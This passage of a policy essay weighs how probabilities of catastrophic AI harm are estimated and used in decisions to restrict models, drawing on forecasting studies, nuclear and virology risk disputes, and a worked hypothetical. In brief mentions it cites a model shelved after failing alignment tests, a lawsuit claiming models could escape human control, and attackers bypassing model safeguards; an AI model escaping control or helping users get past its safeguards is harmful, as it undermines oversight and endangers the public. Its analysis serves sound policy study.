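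Opponents have mostly argued about the costs and motives of regulation and have said little about *p*. Axios's *AI leaders beg* (2026) reports that when Amodei outlined his own legislation in November, Sacks called it "regulatory capture", meaning that established companies were using regulation for their own benefit. The same month, Trump told foreign leaders that the United States opposed "any form of robust regulation", though he accepted that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management, Bloomberg reported.

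### Outcomes

| Dispute | Case for restriction | Main reply | Result by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, 2024 | Large models could enable mass casualties | Small models may be as dangerous, and the bill lacks an empirical basis | Vetoed |
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 2026 | A bypass could unlock dangerous hacking abilities | Weaker public models find the same flaws | Withdrawn, then restored with a new filter |
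| GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | The model failed alignment tests | No public opposition | Shelved by its developer |
| Suit by four nonprofits, November 2026 | New models could escape human control | No ruling on the companies' defence | Undecided |
| Federal bills, 2026 | The government should be able to block dangerous models | Regulation is costly or self-serving | None enacted |

A possibility claim clearly prevailed only in June 2026, for 18 days. Speed may have been part of the reason, because officials acted about a day after Jassy's call, under a power they already had, before Anthropic could finish its tests. By contrast, the opponents of SB 1047 had more than seven months to make their case.

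None of the main replies was a probability estimate, so these disputes can't show whether a possibility claim would beat a good one.

Five cases are also too few to support a general rule, and they are hand-picked. Each became news because somebody tried to restrict a model. A different selection could easily give another impression, for example if it included the open letter of March 2023, whose request for a six-month pause no leading developer followed, or the many models that companies released without public dispute. Outsiders can't yet count the warnings about AI models that the US government set aside. The Information reported in early November 2026 that the administration was refusing to release information about its framework for testing AI models.

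## How probabilities of extreme AI harm are estimated

Researchers have published many estimates of the probability of catastrophic harm from AI, although none of the main arguments in those disputes was such an estimate. The estimation methods come mostly from older fields such as nuclear engineering, geopolitical forecasting and insurance.

### Three questions

According to *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk* (Kaplan and Garrick, 1981), a risk analysis has to answer three questions: what can happen, how likely it is, and how bad it would be. The answers form a list of scenarios, each with a probability and an amount of damage. A very short list for the virology model might look like this (the figures are invented):

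| Scenario | Yearly probability | Deaths | Yearly probability of at least this many deaths | Expected deaths a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contained epidemic | 0.08% | 100,000 | 0.1% | 80 |
| Large epidemic | 0.015% | 1 million | 0.02% | 150 |
| Pandemic | 0.005% | 10 million | 0.005% | 500 |

Kaplan and Garrick call a plot of the fourth column against the third a risk curve. They dislike the common definition of risk as probability times consequence because it equates a rare disaster with a frequent nuisance. A break-even calculation still needs the expected loss, which is 730 deaths a year here. But the list also shows that about two-thirds of those deaths come from the least likely scenario, which is usually the one analysts know least about.

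Any such list of scenarios is incomplete. Critics of a US study of reactor accidents refused to trust it because it left out the scenarios nobody had thought of. Kaplan and Garrick suggest adding a category called "other" and estimating its probability too, starting from the evidence that nothing in it has happened yet. They also point out that the alternatives to building reactors have unforeseen consequences too, so an incomplete list is not in itself a reason to choose one option over another.

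That reply works less well when people know much more about one option than the other. The consequences of keeping an AI model off the market for six months are probably easier to foresee than those of releasing it. In a later paper, Garrick still considered incompleteness the most prominent criticism of quantitative risk analysis.

### Multiplying along an event tree

An event tree answers the question of how likely a scenario is by splitting it into steps. The analyst estimates the chance of each step on the assumption that the earlier ones have succeeded, then multiplies:

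$$P(\text{harm}) = P(s_1)\times P(s_2\mid s_1)\times P(s_3\mid s_1,s_2)\times\cdots$$

Righetti uses the same kind of multiplication for lone attackers. He estimates that about 89,000 people could currently engineer a suitable virus without being stopped, and that a release would have a 20% chance of growing into an epidemic. His baseline risk of 0.15% a year therefore implies roughly one attempt every 130 years. In his scenario of a much more capable AI system, the number of capable people rises elevenfold, to 981,000, but the yearly risk rises only sevenfold, because most of the additional people have no doctorate in laboratory biology and he assumes that such people are less likely to try.

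The ranges around these figures come from a Monte Carlo simulation. A computer picks a random value for each quantity from its plausible range, multiplies the values together, and repeats this many times. The experts and superforecasters who reviewed the model thought the AI system would raise the risk from 0.1% to 0.6% a year, a somewhat smaller increase than Righetti estimated.

Multiplying estimates also multiplies their errors. If all six of Righetti's quantities were too high by a factor of two, the expected deaths would be too high by a factor of 64. Treating linked steps as independent also distorts the estimate. Suppose two safeguards each stop 90% of attackers. If they work independently, 1% of attackers get past both, but if anyone skilled enough to beat one can also beat the other, 10% do.

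A tree also covers only the routes its author includes. Righetti leaves out states and any group of more than five people, so he regards his result as a lower bound on the total biological risk from such a system. Adding one capability, help with discovering new viruses, raises his estimate from 14,000 to 50,000 expected deaths a year.

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) presents similar models for nine kinds of cyberattack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states. Each model combines the number of attackers, how often they try, their chance of success and the damage per successful attack. The team first estimated these quantities for attackers using little or no AI, then for attackers using an AI system that could solve particular security puzzles.

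With the best AI available in October 2025, the estimated yearly losses rose in seven of the nine scenarios, most sharply for amateur phishing. They fell in the other two, state espionage and ransomware attacks on large companies. Murray and colleagues suspect that these falls are partly an artefact, because a language model playing five security experts supplied most of the estimates and tended to give narrower ranges than those in the baseline.

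Human experts estimated only one scenario, ransomware attacks on smaller businesses. The language model's success probabilities were within 6% of theirs on average, but its estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70% lower. When all the estimates were multiplied together, the experts' figure for the increase in risk could be more than ten times the model's. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions, but the comparison does show that the estimates differed much more on how many people would attack and how much damage they would do than on whether an attack would succeed.

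### Asking experts

When there is no data for a step, someone has to guess, and structured elicitation is a set of procedures for guessing more carefully. Murray and colleagues approached 43 security experts, and nine agreed to take part. For each quantity, the experts gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lay within that range. They then discussed one another's reasons in a workshop run by superforecasters and revised their answers in private.

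This was laborious, since a single scenario required 50 sets of estimates from each expert, and it did not remove every mistake. One expert's figure for attackers with AI was a third of their figure for attackers without it, apparently because they overlooked the baseline. Experts whose estimates were far from the group average should also have been less sure of them and given wider ranges, but the correlation between distance from the average and range width was only 0.38.

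The largest recent elicitation about AI covers many more risks in much less detail. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 experts in three rounds in late 2025. It was a Delphi study, in which participants answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and answer again. The experts judged how likely each of 24 risks was to cause a catastrophe by 2030. Assuming nobody took extra precautions, they put the chance above 10% for 18 of them. The highest figure in the study's list of the most severe risks was 21.5%, for AI with dangerous capabilities.

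These figures depend heavily on what counts as a catastrophe. Saeri and colleagues counted any event that caused more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or intangible harm on the scale of a civilisation. At $9 million per life, a million deaths are equivalent to $9 trillion, or 90 times the financial threshold. An expert who gave 20% might have been thinking of an expensive computer failure, so multiplying that 20% by the cost of a pandemic would not give a valid expected loss. The risks also overlap, so adding up the 24 probabilities would count some disasters twice. Saeri and colleagues describe the results as a summary of what experts believe rather than as calibrated frequencies.

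### The 2022 tournament and its record

In a forecasting tournament, unlike a survey, the organisers score the answers once the outcomes are known. The best-known tournament on catastrophes is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. In it, 169 superforecasters and specialists made forecasts on 172 questions and tried to change one another's minds.

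The median AI specialist gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. Members of each group also disagreed with one another. Among the AI specialists, a quarter said 12% or more and a quarter said 0.25% or less.

By 2025, 38 of the questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that both groups had underestimated AI progress, superforecasters more than specialists. In July 2025, AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance of happening by then, and specialists 8.6%. Across four measures of AI progress, superforecasters had given the outcomes that occurred an average probability of 9.7%, and specialists 24.6%.

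Across all the resolved questions, however, which also covered energy and weapons, the two groups were about equally accurate. Individual forecasters from either group did no better than a formula that assumed nothing would change, partly because many of the questions concerned unlikely events that did not happen. The median of everyone's forecasts was considerably more accurate. But people who did well on the short-term questions had much the same views about long-term catastrophe as people who did badly, so the record so far gives no reason to prefer the specialists' 3% estimate of extinction risk to the other group's 0.38%.

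### Forecasts about AI and epidemics

In a 2025 survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median expert put the risk of a large human-caused epidemic at 0.3% a year, rising to 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test. Most participants didn't expect that to happen until after 2030. The institute's paper *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports that OpenAI's o3 had matched such a team by April 2025, a few months after the participants answered.

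The experts had therefore described a 1.5% risk as a distant possibility when the condition for it was about to be met. In a scenario where AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus, the median expert put the risk at 1.25%. That estimate fell to 0.4% if AI companies also made their safeguards hard to get around and DNA suppliers had to screen their customers and orders. If such an epidemic would cost $1 trillion, as in the earlier examples, those measures would be worth up to $8.5 billion a year.

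The forecasters made the opposite mistake when predicting laboratory skill, which is not the same as a test score. Before the results of the trial with 153 novices came out, Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, asked 77 people to predict what share of each group would complete the core tasks. The table shows the median predictions.

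| Forecasters | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| 30 superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| 17 virologists | 30% | 40% |
| All 77, including 30 biosecurity experts | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists' estimates were the least accurate, even though they knew the most about the work, but the groups were too small for the differences between them to be statistically significant. The virologists may have forgotten how hard the techniques are for a beginner.

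Most forecasters had expected AI to reach expert scores later than it did and to help beginners more than it did. The 1.5% estimate assumes some connection between AI's scores and how much it helps beginners, so the trial is a reason to lower the estimate, at least for the models of mid-2025. Parry and colleagues showed the results to 65 of the forecasters and surveyed them again. Twenty-six lowered their estimate of the risk of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. The forecasts also moved closer together. In the first survey, a quarter of participants had put the risk at 0.005% or less and another quarter at 1% or more.

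### The 2026 expert panel

The Forecasting Research Institute now surveys a standing panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. In May and June 2026 it asked them how likely AI was to cause a global catastrophe, meaning one that kills over a tenth of the world's population (about 800 million people today) within five years. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the median expert's answers for two possible worlds, one in which AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030 and one in which it matches or surpasses the best people at both mental and physical tasks.

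| Catastrophe by | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

Experts' estimates of the probability of extreme AI harm differ by a factor of five for 2050 and about twelve for 2030, depending on how fast AI progresses. An estimate that doesn't specify how capable AI will become therefore leaves out one of the factors that most affect experts' answers.

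The panel considered smaller disasters much more likely. The median expert gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by 2050, and the median superforecaster gave 70%. For such an event by 2031, both groups gave at most about a one in four chance.

This is hard to reconcile with the Delphi study, whose experts gave a single category of risk a 21.5% probability by 2030, even though their threshold was a million deaths instead of 50. The Delphi study counted intangible harms, such as damage to democracy, which may explain part of the gap. The rest probably comes from differences in the participants and the wording of the questions.

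Question wording has caused the panel other problems. The comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* show that an outside critic found an error in how the institute had framed a question that involved predicting other people's judgements, and that the institute revised its report. In the 2026 survey, the median expert gave a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the EU would restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, but this didn't count as restricting an initial release because both models were already out.

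### Separating the storytellers from the underwriters

All these methods start from disasters that somebody has already imagined. *Dark Speculation* proposes a way to imagine more of them without judging a disaster more likely because it makes a good story. One team writes detailed scenarios of AI catastrophes. Insurance underwriters, who normally price risks, then estimate how likely each scenario is and what it would cost. Decision-makers combine the results, and the teams repeat the exercise.

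Keeping the teams apart makes sense because someone who has spent a month working out the details of a story about a rogue laboratory may well find it more believable than they should. An underwriter with forty such stories to price should be less attached to any of them.

The proposal sorts catastrophes into those that have happened, those that people have imagined but not seen, and those that nobody has imagined. An analyst who relies only on the first group will estimate the risk of an AI-assisted epidemic at zero. Writing scenarios moves events from the third group into the second, where underwriters can price them. In its simplest form, the model of losses over a period *t* is

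$$X(t)=\sum_{i=1}^{N(t)} Z_i$$

where *N(t)* is the number of catastrophes and $Z_i$ the loss from each. If catastrophes happen on average once in 1,000 years and each costs $1 trillion on average, the expected loss is $1 billion a year. The underwriters' task is to supply those two averages.

US terrorism insurance provides a precedent. In 2024 a government programme asked insurers to estimate their losses from a hypothetical car bomb at a particular street corner in Atlanta, at 11 on a Tuesday morning, with 15,000 curies of radioactive caesium in the car and a light wind from the southwest. The estimates had to cover property damage, interrupted business and injured workers.

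But the insurers only had to estimate the losses, because the programme told them to assume that the bomb had gone off. They answered Kaplan and Garrick's question about how bad the event would be, but not the one about how likely it was. Underwriters normally set probabilities from past claims, and there are none for AI catastrophes. The proposal would probably yield a better list and better estimates of damage, but its probabilities would still come from expert judgement.

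### Narayanan and Kapoor's critique

*AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* argues that a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic in only three ways, and that all three fail for human extinction caused by AI.

One way to estimate the probability of an event is to count similar cases. Car insurers can do this because they have records of many similar drivers. For extinction by AI, people have drawn on animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that we can't learn from these cases whether anyone will build an AI far more capable than people, or lose control of it.

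Another way to estimate a probability is to calculate it from a theory. Scientists have never seen an asteroid wipe out a civilisation, but they can extrapolate from the thousands of small impacts they have observed to large ones, because they understand the physics well. Nobody has a comparable theory of how technology and governments will develop.

The remaining reason to trust a forecast is the forecaster's own record, but skill at one kind of forecasting may not carry over to another. Few people would believe an excellent election forecaster who announced that aliens would land within a year. Extinction forecasts also take decades to check, and if extinction happened, no one would be alive to check them.

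Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that the published figures are too high, because people who worry about AI are more likely to study it or take up forecasting. They conclude that governments should not restrict AI development based on these figures. They do not object to forecasts of nearer milestones, such as test scores or the effect of AI on jobs, since people can check those and learn from the results.

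### Why small probabilities resist scoring

Forecasts of rare events are hard to grade, even when the events are ordinary. Tournaments often use the Brier score, which *Gambling under unknown probabilities as a proxy for real world decisions* (2023) explains. A forecaster who gives an event a probability of *q* scores $(1-q)^2$ if it happens and $q^2$ if it doesn't, and lower scores are better. The main alternative is the logarithmic score. Written as a penalty, it is $-\ln q$ if the event happens and $-\ln(1-q)$ if it doesn't.

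Suppose one forecaster gives a catastrophe a 0.1% chance this year and another gives it 1%.

| Score and outcome | Forecast of 0.1% | Forecast of 1% | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brier, no catastrophe | 0.000001 | 0.0001 | about 0.0001 |
| Brier, catastrophe | 0.998 | 0.980 | 0.018 |
| Logarithmic, no catastrophe | 0.001 | 0.010 | 0.009 |
| Logarithmic, catastrophe | 6.9 | 4.6 | 2.3 |

The forecasts differ tenfold, but after an uneventful year their Brier scores differ by only 0.0001. Scores on a tournament's other questions, about elections or prices, vary thousands of times as much, so this difference barely affects a forecaster's overall score.

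Waiting to see whether a catastrophe happens does little to show which forecast is right. The chance of a century without one is 90% if the yearly risk is 0.1% and 37% if it is 1%, so a century without a catastrophe would favour the lower forecast by only about two and a half to one. It would take about 330 years without a catastrophe to favour the lower forecast by 20 to one, whereas a single catastrophe would favour the higher forecast by ten to one.

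The Brier score also barely penalises forecasts that are much too low, as *The problem with the Brier score* argues. If an event has a true probability of 0.5%, a forecaster who says zero will on average outscore one who says 1.1%, although the first has ruled the event out and the second's estimate is only about twice the true probability. Under the logarithmic score, a forecaster who says zero receives an infinite penalty if the event happens. Narayanan and Kapoor think this penalty encourages unsure forecasters to choose the top of their range.

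*Who has the best probabilities?* (2025) describes another score, suited to events such as earthquakes, that deliberately treats "it happened" and "it didn't" differently. With *X* equal to 1 if the event happens and 0 otherwise, the forecaster earns

$$X\ln q + 1 - q$$

When *q* is small, the gap between two forecasters' scores is almost the same under this rule as under the logarithmic score, so we can't identify the better forecaster any faster by using it.

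Narayanan and Kapoor illustrate the problem with two forecasters who know the true probability of every event. One reports it accurately, while the other never reports a probability below 1%. They calculate that showing the accurate forecaster is better would take around a hundred million forecasts with the logarithmic score and around a trillion with the Brier score. They conclude that a habit of overestimating tail risks is impossible to detect.

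That claim is too strong. The numbers are so large because the calculation adds up scores from every question, including the 99% on which the two forecasters agree. A tester could instead count how many of the events the cautious forecaster put at 1% happened. In the example, these events have an average probability of 0.5%, and a few thousand of them would usually reveal the exaggeration. If their true probabilities were closer to one in a million, 300 would be enough, by the same arithmetic as for 300 clean tests of a model.

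Testing forecasters directly on AI catastrophes is still impractical, because there are not 300 independent ones to ask about. A tester could collect that many forecasts about coups or bank failures, but a good record on those may not carry over to AI catastrophes, just as an election expert's record may not carry over to questions about aliens.

### Can governments do without a number?

Any decision to release or restrict a model depends on an assumption about the probability of harm, even if nobody estimates it. A minister who rejects every forecast still has to release the virology model or restrict it. Releasing it instead of imposing the $1 billion restriction described earlier makes sense only if the restriction would lower the chance of an attack by less than one in a thousand. A minister who releases the model therefore relies on that assumption without having to defend it. Kaplan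 and Garrick reply similarly to people who complain of too little data: "there is nothing else one can do but use probability".

The implied number is only a bound, though, and may not reflect anything the minister believes. Narayanan and Kapoor could also answer that a government owes the public a reason for restricting people's freedom, and that a number it can't explain is not a reason. They recommend policies that would help whether the risk is large or negligible. This is good advice for precautions that impose little burden. But a burdensome restriction is justified only if the harm is likely enough, so its supporters and opponents both need a view about whether it is.

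Another reply, posted by a reader under the essay, is that the uncertainty applies in both directions. Narayanan and Kapoor say that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk of extinction, which is itself a claim about an unprecedented event. They look only for reasons why forecasts might be too high, on the grounds that whoever wants to restrict freedom must justify the estimate. That principle assigns the burden of proof, but it is not evidence that the risk is low. They also advise users of these forecasts to trust forecasting experts over AI experts. Results since then are mixed, because superforecasters were worse at predicting AI progress but better at predicting the laboratory trial.

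Numbers are also less ambiguous than words. In 1961 President Kennedy's military advisers told him that the plan to invade Cuba at the Bay of Pigs had a "fair chance" of success. The invasion failed badly, and *Improving Geopolitical Risk Assessments* reports that Gray, an officer involved in the assessment, came to believe that his imprecise language had contributed to the blunder. A minister who hears that an AI catastrophe is "unlikely" could similarly misunderstand how likely the forecaster thinks it is. A number would avoid that misunderstanding, though it could still be wrong.

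The critique is most convincing about extinction. Epidemics and cyberattacks have happened before, and researchers can test individual steps toward them, as they did with the 153 novices. Parry and colleagues also asked forecasters how they would estimate the yearly risk of a large outbreak if a new trial found that 25% of novices succeeded with AI and only 5% without it. The median estimate rose from 0.3% to 0.7%. That increase of 0.4 percentage points is four times the break-even probability for the $1 billion restriction, so a trial of current models could give the minister a reason to impose it.

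## What a good-faith estimate would need

Two older disputes show how a probability estimate can fail to settle whether to restrict an activity. Scientists who disagreed about dangerous virus research published estimates of accident risk that differed by a factor of about two billion. The US government published very low odds of a nuclear disaster and disowned them three years later.

### Two estimates of a laboratory accident

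Around 2011, researchers altered a bird flu virus so that it spread through the air between ferrets, which scientists use as stand-ins for people. Supporters expected such work to help predict pandemics, and critics feared that an altered virus would escape and start one. In October 2014 the US government paused new funding for such experiments while it assessed the risks.

Lipsitch and Inglesby (2014) supported the pause with a calculation in *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*. US records showed four infected workers in high-containment laboratories over 2,044 laboratory-years, or at least 0.2% per laboratory-year. Estimates of the chance that such an infection would spread widely ran from 5% to 60%. Multiplying the two gave a 0.01% to 0.1% chance of a pandemic for each year that a laboratory did this work.

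Ron Fouchier, who ran some of the ferret experiments in Rotterdam, reached a very different estimate for his own laboratory. In *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets*, he wrote that a worker there would catch the virus and pass it on less than once in 33 billion years.

The two sides used different units, so their estimates are compared here per full-time worker per year. Lipsitch and Inglesby's was 0.05% to 0.6%, based on a second set of records from a US government institute. Fouchier's was $2.5\times10^{-13}$ to $3\times10^{-12}$, about two billion times lower. The table shows where the difference comes from.

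| Source of the difference | Factor | Basis for Fouchier's value |
|---|---|---|
| Record of past infections | 700 | No viral infections among people with access to certain US laboratories |
| Stricter equipment, training and procedures | 10 | Assumption |
| Vaccinated workers | 3 | Studies of the general population |
| Early antiviral treatment | 5 | Studies of human and bird flu |
| Less virus shed by vaccinated, treated workers | 100 | Assumption, with some supporting studies |
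| Quarantine | 100 | About 100 contacts cut to one or none |
| Virus adapted to ferrets, not people | 2 | Assumption |

In *Reply to "Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets"*, Lipsitch and Inglesby called the factor of 10 "arbitrary" and thought that vaccines and drugs would make a worker 5 to 8 times less infectious, not 100. They also objected to the first row. Fouchier had excluded infections with bacteria but still counted the years from bacteria laboratories. And a record of no infections in *n* years is compatible with a rate of up to 3/*n*, by the same rule that applies to clean tests of an AI model.

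The multiplication is an even bigger problem, because several safeguards can fail together. Quarantine and prompt treatment help only if somebody notices the exposure. In three incidents at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), staff moved dangerous material out of a secure laboratory believing it was harmless. Suppose one infection in 100 goes unnoticed and then spreads as easily as Lipsitch and Inglesby assumed. The chance of onward spread would be at least 0.05% to 0.6%, which is 200 times Fouchier's figure, however well the safeguards worked in the other 99 cases.

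In *Reply to “Comments on Fouchier’s Calculation of Risk and Elapsed Time”*, Fouchier (2015) later accepted three of the criticisms. He agreed that the factor of 10 needed more analysis, that vaccines were not readily available for some of the viruses, and that biosafety measures could not prevent deliberate theft. He did not give a revised figure.

A minister could not have settled this dispute by averaging the two estimates, because the result depends on the type of average. The ordinary average is half the higher estimate, while the geometric average is about 45,000 times lower than that estimate. Farber suggests that when two models of a situation have completely different implications, people probably don't understand the situation, and the truth may differ from both.

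### The Rasmussen report

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), usually called the Rasmussen report after the MIT professor who directed it, took 60 people three years. No large US commercial reactor had melted down in about 200 reactor-years of operation, so the team had to calculate the probability of a meltdown from the failure rates of valves, pumps and other parts. The study concluded that a person living near a reactor had a one in five billion chance per year of dying in a reactor accident. It put the uncertainty in its accident probabilities at a factor of five in either direction.

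Members of Congress had misgivings, and the Commission appointed a review panel under Harold Lewis. *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues, 1978) found that the error bounds were "greatly understated". Data were scarce and some of the statistics were wrong. Like Fouchier's calculation, the original estimate was also weak on common-cause failures, in which one event, such as a fire, disables several safety systems at once.

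The panel also found mistakes that overstated the risk. For example, Rasmussen's team had given operators no credit for improvising during an accident. Lewis and colleagues could not say whether the true risk was higher or lower than the published one. Science Applications, Inc.'s *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review* concluded that the average was most likely 12 times too high, but also found the error bars too small by a factor of 13.

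In January 1979 the Commission withdrew its endorsement of the report's executive summary. Its chairman told Congress that the Commission no longer regarded the estimate of overall accident risk as reliable (Hendrie, 1979).

### Nine requirements

These disputes suggest nine things that an estimate of a tail risk from AI should include. The table gives a test for each.

| What to include | Test |
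|---|---|
| The harm and the period | Could opponents agree afterwards on whether it had happened? |
| The models, users and years covered | Can a reader work out the risk for one model in one year? |
| The marginal risk | Are there two figures, one with the model and one without it? |
| A range that allows for model error | Is it wider than the range that the uncertain inputs produce? |
| Dissenting estimates | Can a reader find the input that divides the experts? |
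| Who gains from a low or a high figure | Does the list include the estimators and their critics? |
| The costs and risks of restriction | Do they cover the same period and have a range of their own? |
| The decision threshold | Did somebody publish it before the estimate? |
| Evidence that would change the figure | Could somebody collect it before the decision, or soon after? |

A vaguely defined harm can make a risk look smaller than it is. The best-known graphs in the Rasmussen report counted only people who would die soon after a reactor accident, and the report dealt with later cancers elsewhere. Someone who skipped the footnote could read that other accidents were 10,000 times more likely to kill large numbers of people without noticing that the comparison left those cancers out.

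Scope can change a figure just as much. Lynn Klotz, another critic, multiplied Fouchier's estimate by 300 to cover 30 laboratories for ten years. Fouchier answered that only slightly more than a handful of laboratories did such work. An assessment commissioned by the US government put the yearly chance of a pandemic from a research accident in the United States at 0.002% to 0.1%. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* doubles this to include deliberate misuse and multiplies the result by four to include other countries, which gives 0.016% to 0.8%. Both ranges could be right because they cover different sets of risks. An AI developer might likewise quote the risk from one model in one year while a critic quotes the risk from every model over a decade.

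Marginal risk matters because a large background risk can hide an added one. Fouchier argued that because natural flu pandemics occur about every 30 years, the next one is far more likely to come from nature than from a laboratory. That may well be true, but it doesn't show that the added risk is worth taking.

The range needs to include model error because a computer simulation covers only the uncertainty that somebody entered. Lewis and colleagues considered it impossible to list every way a reactor could fail, so they asked analysts to show with reasonable assurance that anything they left out was small.

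Dissent is useful when readers can see it. Frank von Hippel, a member of the panel, recorded in a footnote his doubt that the method could show with high confidence that meltdowns were much rarer than experience had already established. His colleagues recommended using the method more widely. If the panel had written a compromise sentence instead, the Commission would not have seen the disagreement.

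If an estimator has a stake in the result, that is a reason to check the assumptions that favour it, though it does not make them wrong. Fouchier disclosed that he worked in the field, received European and US funding for it and held a related patent. The Atomic Energy Commission, which began the Rasmussen study, also ran the government's nuclear power programme. People can also gain from a high estimate of risk. A campaign group may raise more money, a safety company may sell more filters, and a developer may get a rival's model off the market.

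Lipsitch and Inglesby handled the downsides of restriction fairly well. They compared the experiments with what the same money could achieve in safer flu research, and they acknowledged that opponents of the pause feared it would harm laboratories and careers. They also listed five reasons why their risk estimate might be too high and three why it might be too low.

Neither dispute had a numerical threshold. The Rasmussen report left it to society to judge what risk was acceptable. *Reconsidering the need for gain-of-function research on enhanced potential pandemic pathogens* lists the US criteria for funding the virus experiments, which included whether risks could be "sufficiently mitigated and managed". OpenAI similarly asks whether its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" risk. Fouchier called his estimated risk negligible, noting that the Earth is only about five billion years old. People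 who choose a threshold after seeing the estimate can pick one that gives the answer they wanted.

Finally, estimators should name the evidence that would change their minds. Lipsitch and Inglesby asked the CDC to publish infections by type of laboratory. Those records would have helped resolve the largest factor in the table of differences.

### What to ask of a possibility claim

Someone who claims only that a harm could happen has no figure to defend, but can still describe a causal path from the model to the harm, identify its weakest step and say what would count against the claim. If warnings aren't held to this standard, good ones get lost among bad ones. Lewis's panel complained that in the reactor debate a peer comment had come to mean "anything written by anybody to anybody asserting anything about anything." Some of the Commission's staff had responded with a "siege mentality"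 and defended even a calculation that the panel thought indefensible.

In the first adviser's story, a biologist with a grudge gets past the model's safeguards, uses its help to make a virus, and releases it, and the virus spreads. Making the virus may be the weakest step, since nearly all the novices in the 2025 laboratory trial failed with or without AI. The adviser would need to explain why a trained biologist would do better. The adviser could also agree that a trial in which trained biologists gained nothing from the model would count against the claim. If the adviser would not accept any result as evidence against the claim, the minister has little reason to act on it.

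Opponents of restriction should meet the same demands. If they argue that a reckless rival could take the lead, they should identify a plausible rival and give some evidence that it tests its models less carefully. The argument that the research could have benefits nobody foresees is weaker because, as Lipsitch and Inglesby observe, whatever research scientists do instead could also have such benefits.

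These requirements exclude harms that nobody has imagined yet, which is a real drawback. But if nobody can describe how a model would lead to a harm, the possibility of that harm gives no reason to restrict one model rather than another. It is a better reason for general precautions, such as monitoring how people use all advanced models.

### A hypothetical estimate

Every figure in this example is invented. The second adviser starts with a 0.01% yearly chance that the virology model "helps cause an attack". The adviser then defines the harm as a human-caused epidemic that begins within a year of the model's release and kills at least 100,000 people, at an average cost of $1 trillion. The estimate covers this one model and all its users, and counts only the risk that the model adds.

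The adviser expects 0.02 serious attempts a year, thinks the model raises each attempt's chance of producing a working virus by 2.5 percentage points, and expects one release in five to grow into such an epidemic:

$$0.02\times0.025\times0.2=0.0001=0.01\%$$

Each of the first two inputs could be wrong by a factor of four (two doublings) in either direction, and the third by a factor of two (one doubling). If the errors are independent, they partly offset one another. Their combined size in doublings is

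$$\sqrt{2^2+2^2+1^2}=3$$

which is a factor of eight. The range is therefore about 0.001% to 0.08%. If each input's range has a 90% chance of containing the true value, so does this one. The average is about 0.02%, assuming the errors follow a bell curve when measured in doublings. It is twice the original figure because the high values pull it up more than the low ones pull it down, and it is the average that belongs in an expected loss.

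Next comes model error. The adviser admits a 10% chance that the reasoning is badly wrong, perhaps because it leaves out attackers who work in teams. A dissenting expert who believes this puts the added risk at 0.5%. Including that possibility raises the average to

$$0.9\times0.022\%+0.1\times0.5\%\approx0.07\%$$

and widens the range to between 0.001% and 0.5%. The adviser discloses past consulting work for the developer, and the expert discloses a salary from a group that campaigns for restrictions.

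The proposed restriction would limit the model to vetted customers. It would cost $600 million a year in lost business and $200 million in delayed medical research, and would prevent four-fifths of the added risk. The break-even probability is $800 million divided by four-fifths of $1 trillion, or 0.1%. The minister published this threshold before the estimate arrived.

| Version of the estimate | Added yearly risk | Compared with 0.1% |
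|---|---|---|
| Original figure | 0.01% | Below |
| Range from uncertain inputs | 0.001% to 0.08% | Entirely below |
| Range including model error | 0.001% to 0.5% | On both sides |

Only the narrower range settles the decision, in favour of release. The average of 0.07% still favours release, but it would favour restriction if the chance that the reasoning is badly wrong were above about 16%. Nobody can reliably tell a 10% chance from a 20% one.

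The minister can at least work out what better evidence would be worth. If the dissenting expert is right, the restriction would prevent an expected loss of $4 billion a year at a cost of $800 million, a net gain of $3.2 billion. The adviser gives this case a 10% chance, so finding out for certain whether the expert is right would be worth about $320 million a year. A $20 million study of whether teams could use the model in this way would be well worth funding even if it answered only part of the question.

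The wider range can also settle decisions about other precautions:

| Precaution | Yearly cost | Share of added risk prevented | Break-even probability | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filter | $2 million | Half | 0.0004% | Adopt |
| Vetted customers only | $800 million | Four-fifths | 0.1% | Unsettled |
| Full withdrawal | $10 billion | All | 1% | Reject |

The minister could therefore require the filter now, reject full withdrawal, and pay for the study before deciding on vetted access. All three decisions could change if the average cost of an epidemic were much higher or lower than $1 trillion, so a real estimate would need a range for that cost too.

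### Who could audit an estimate?

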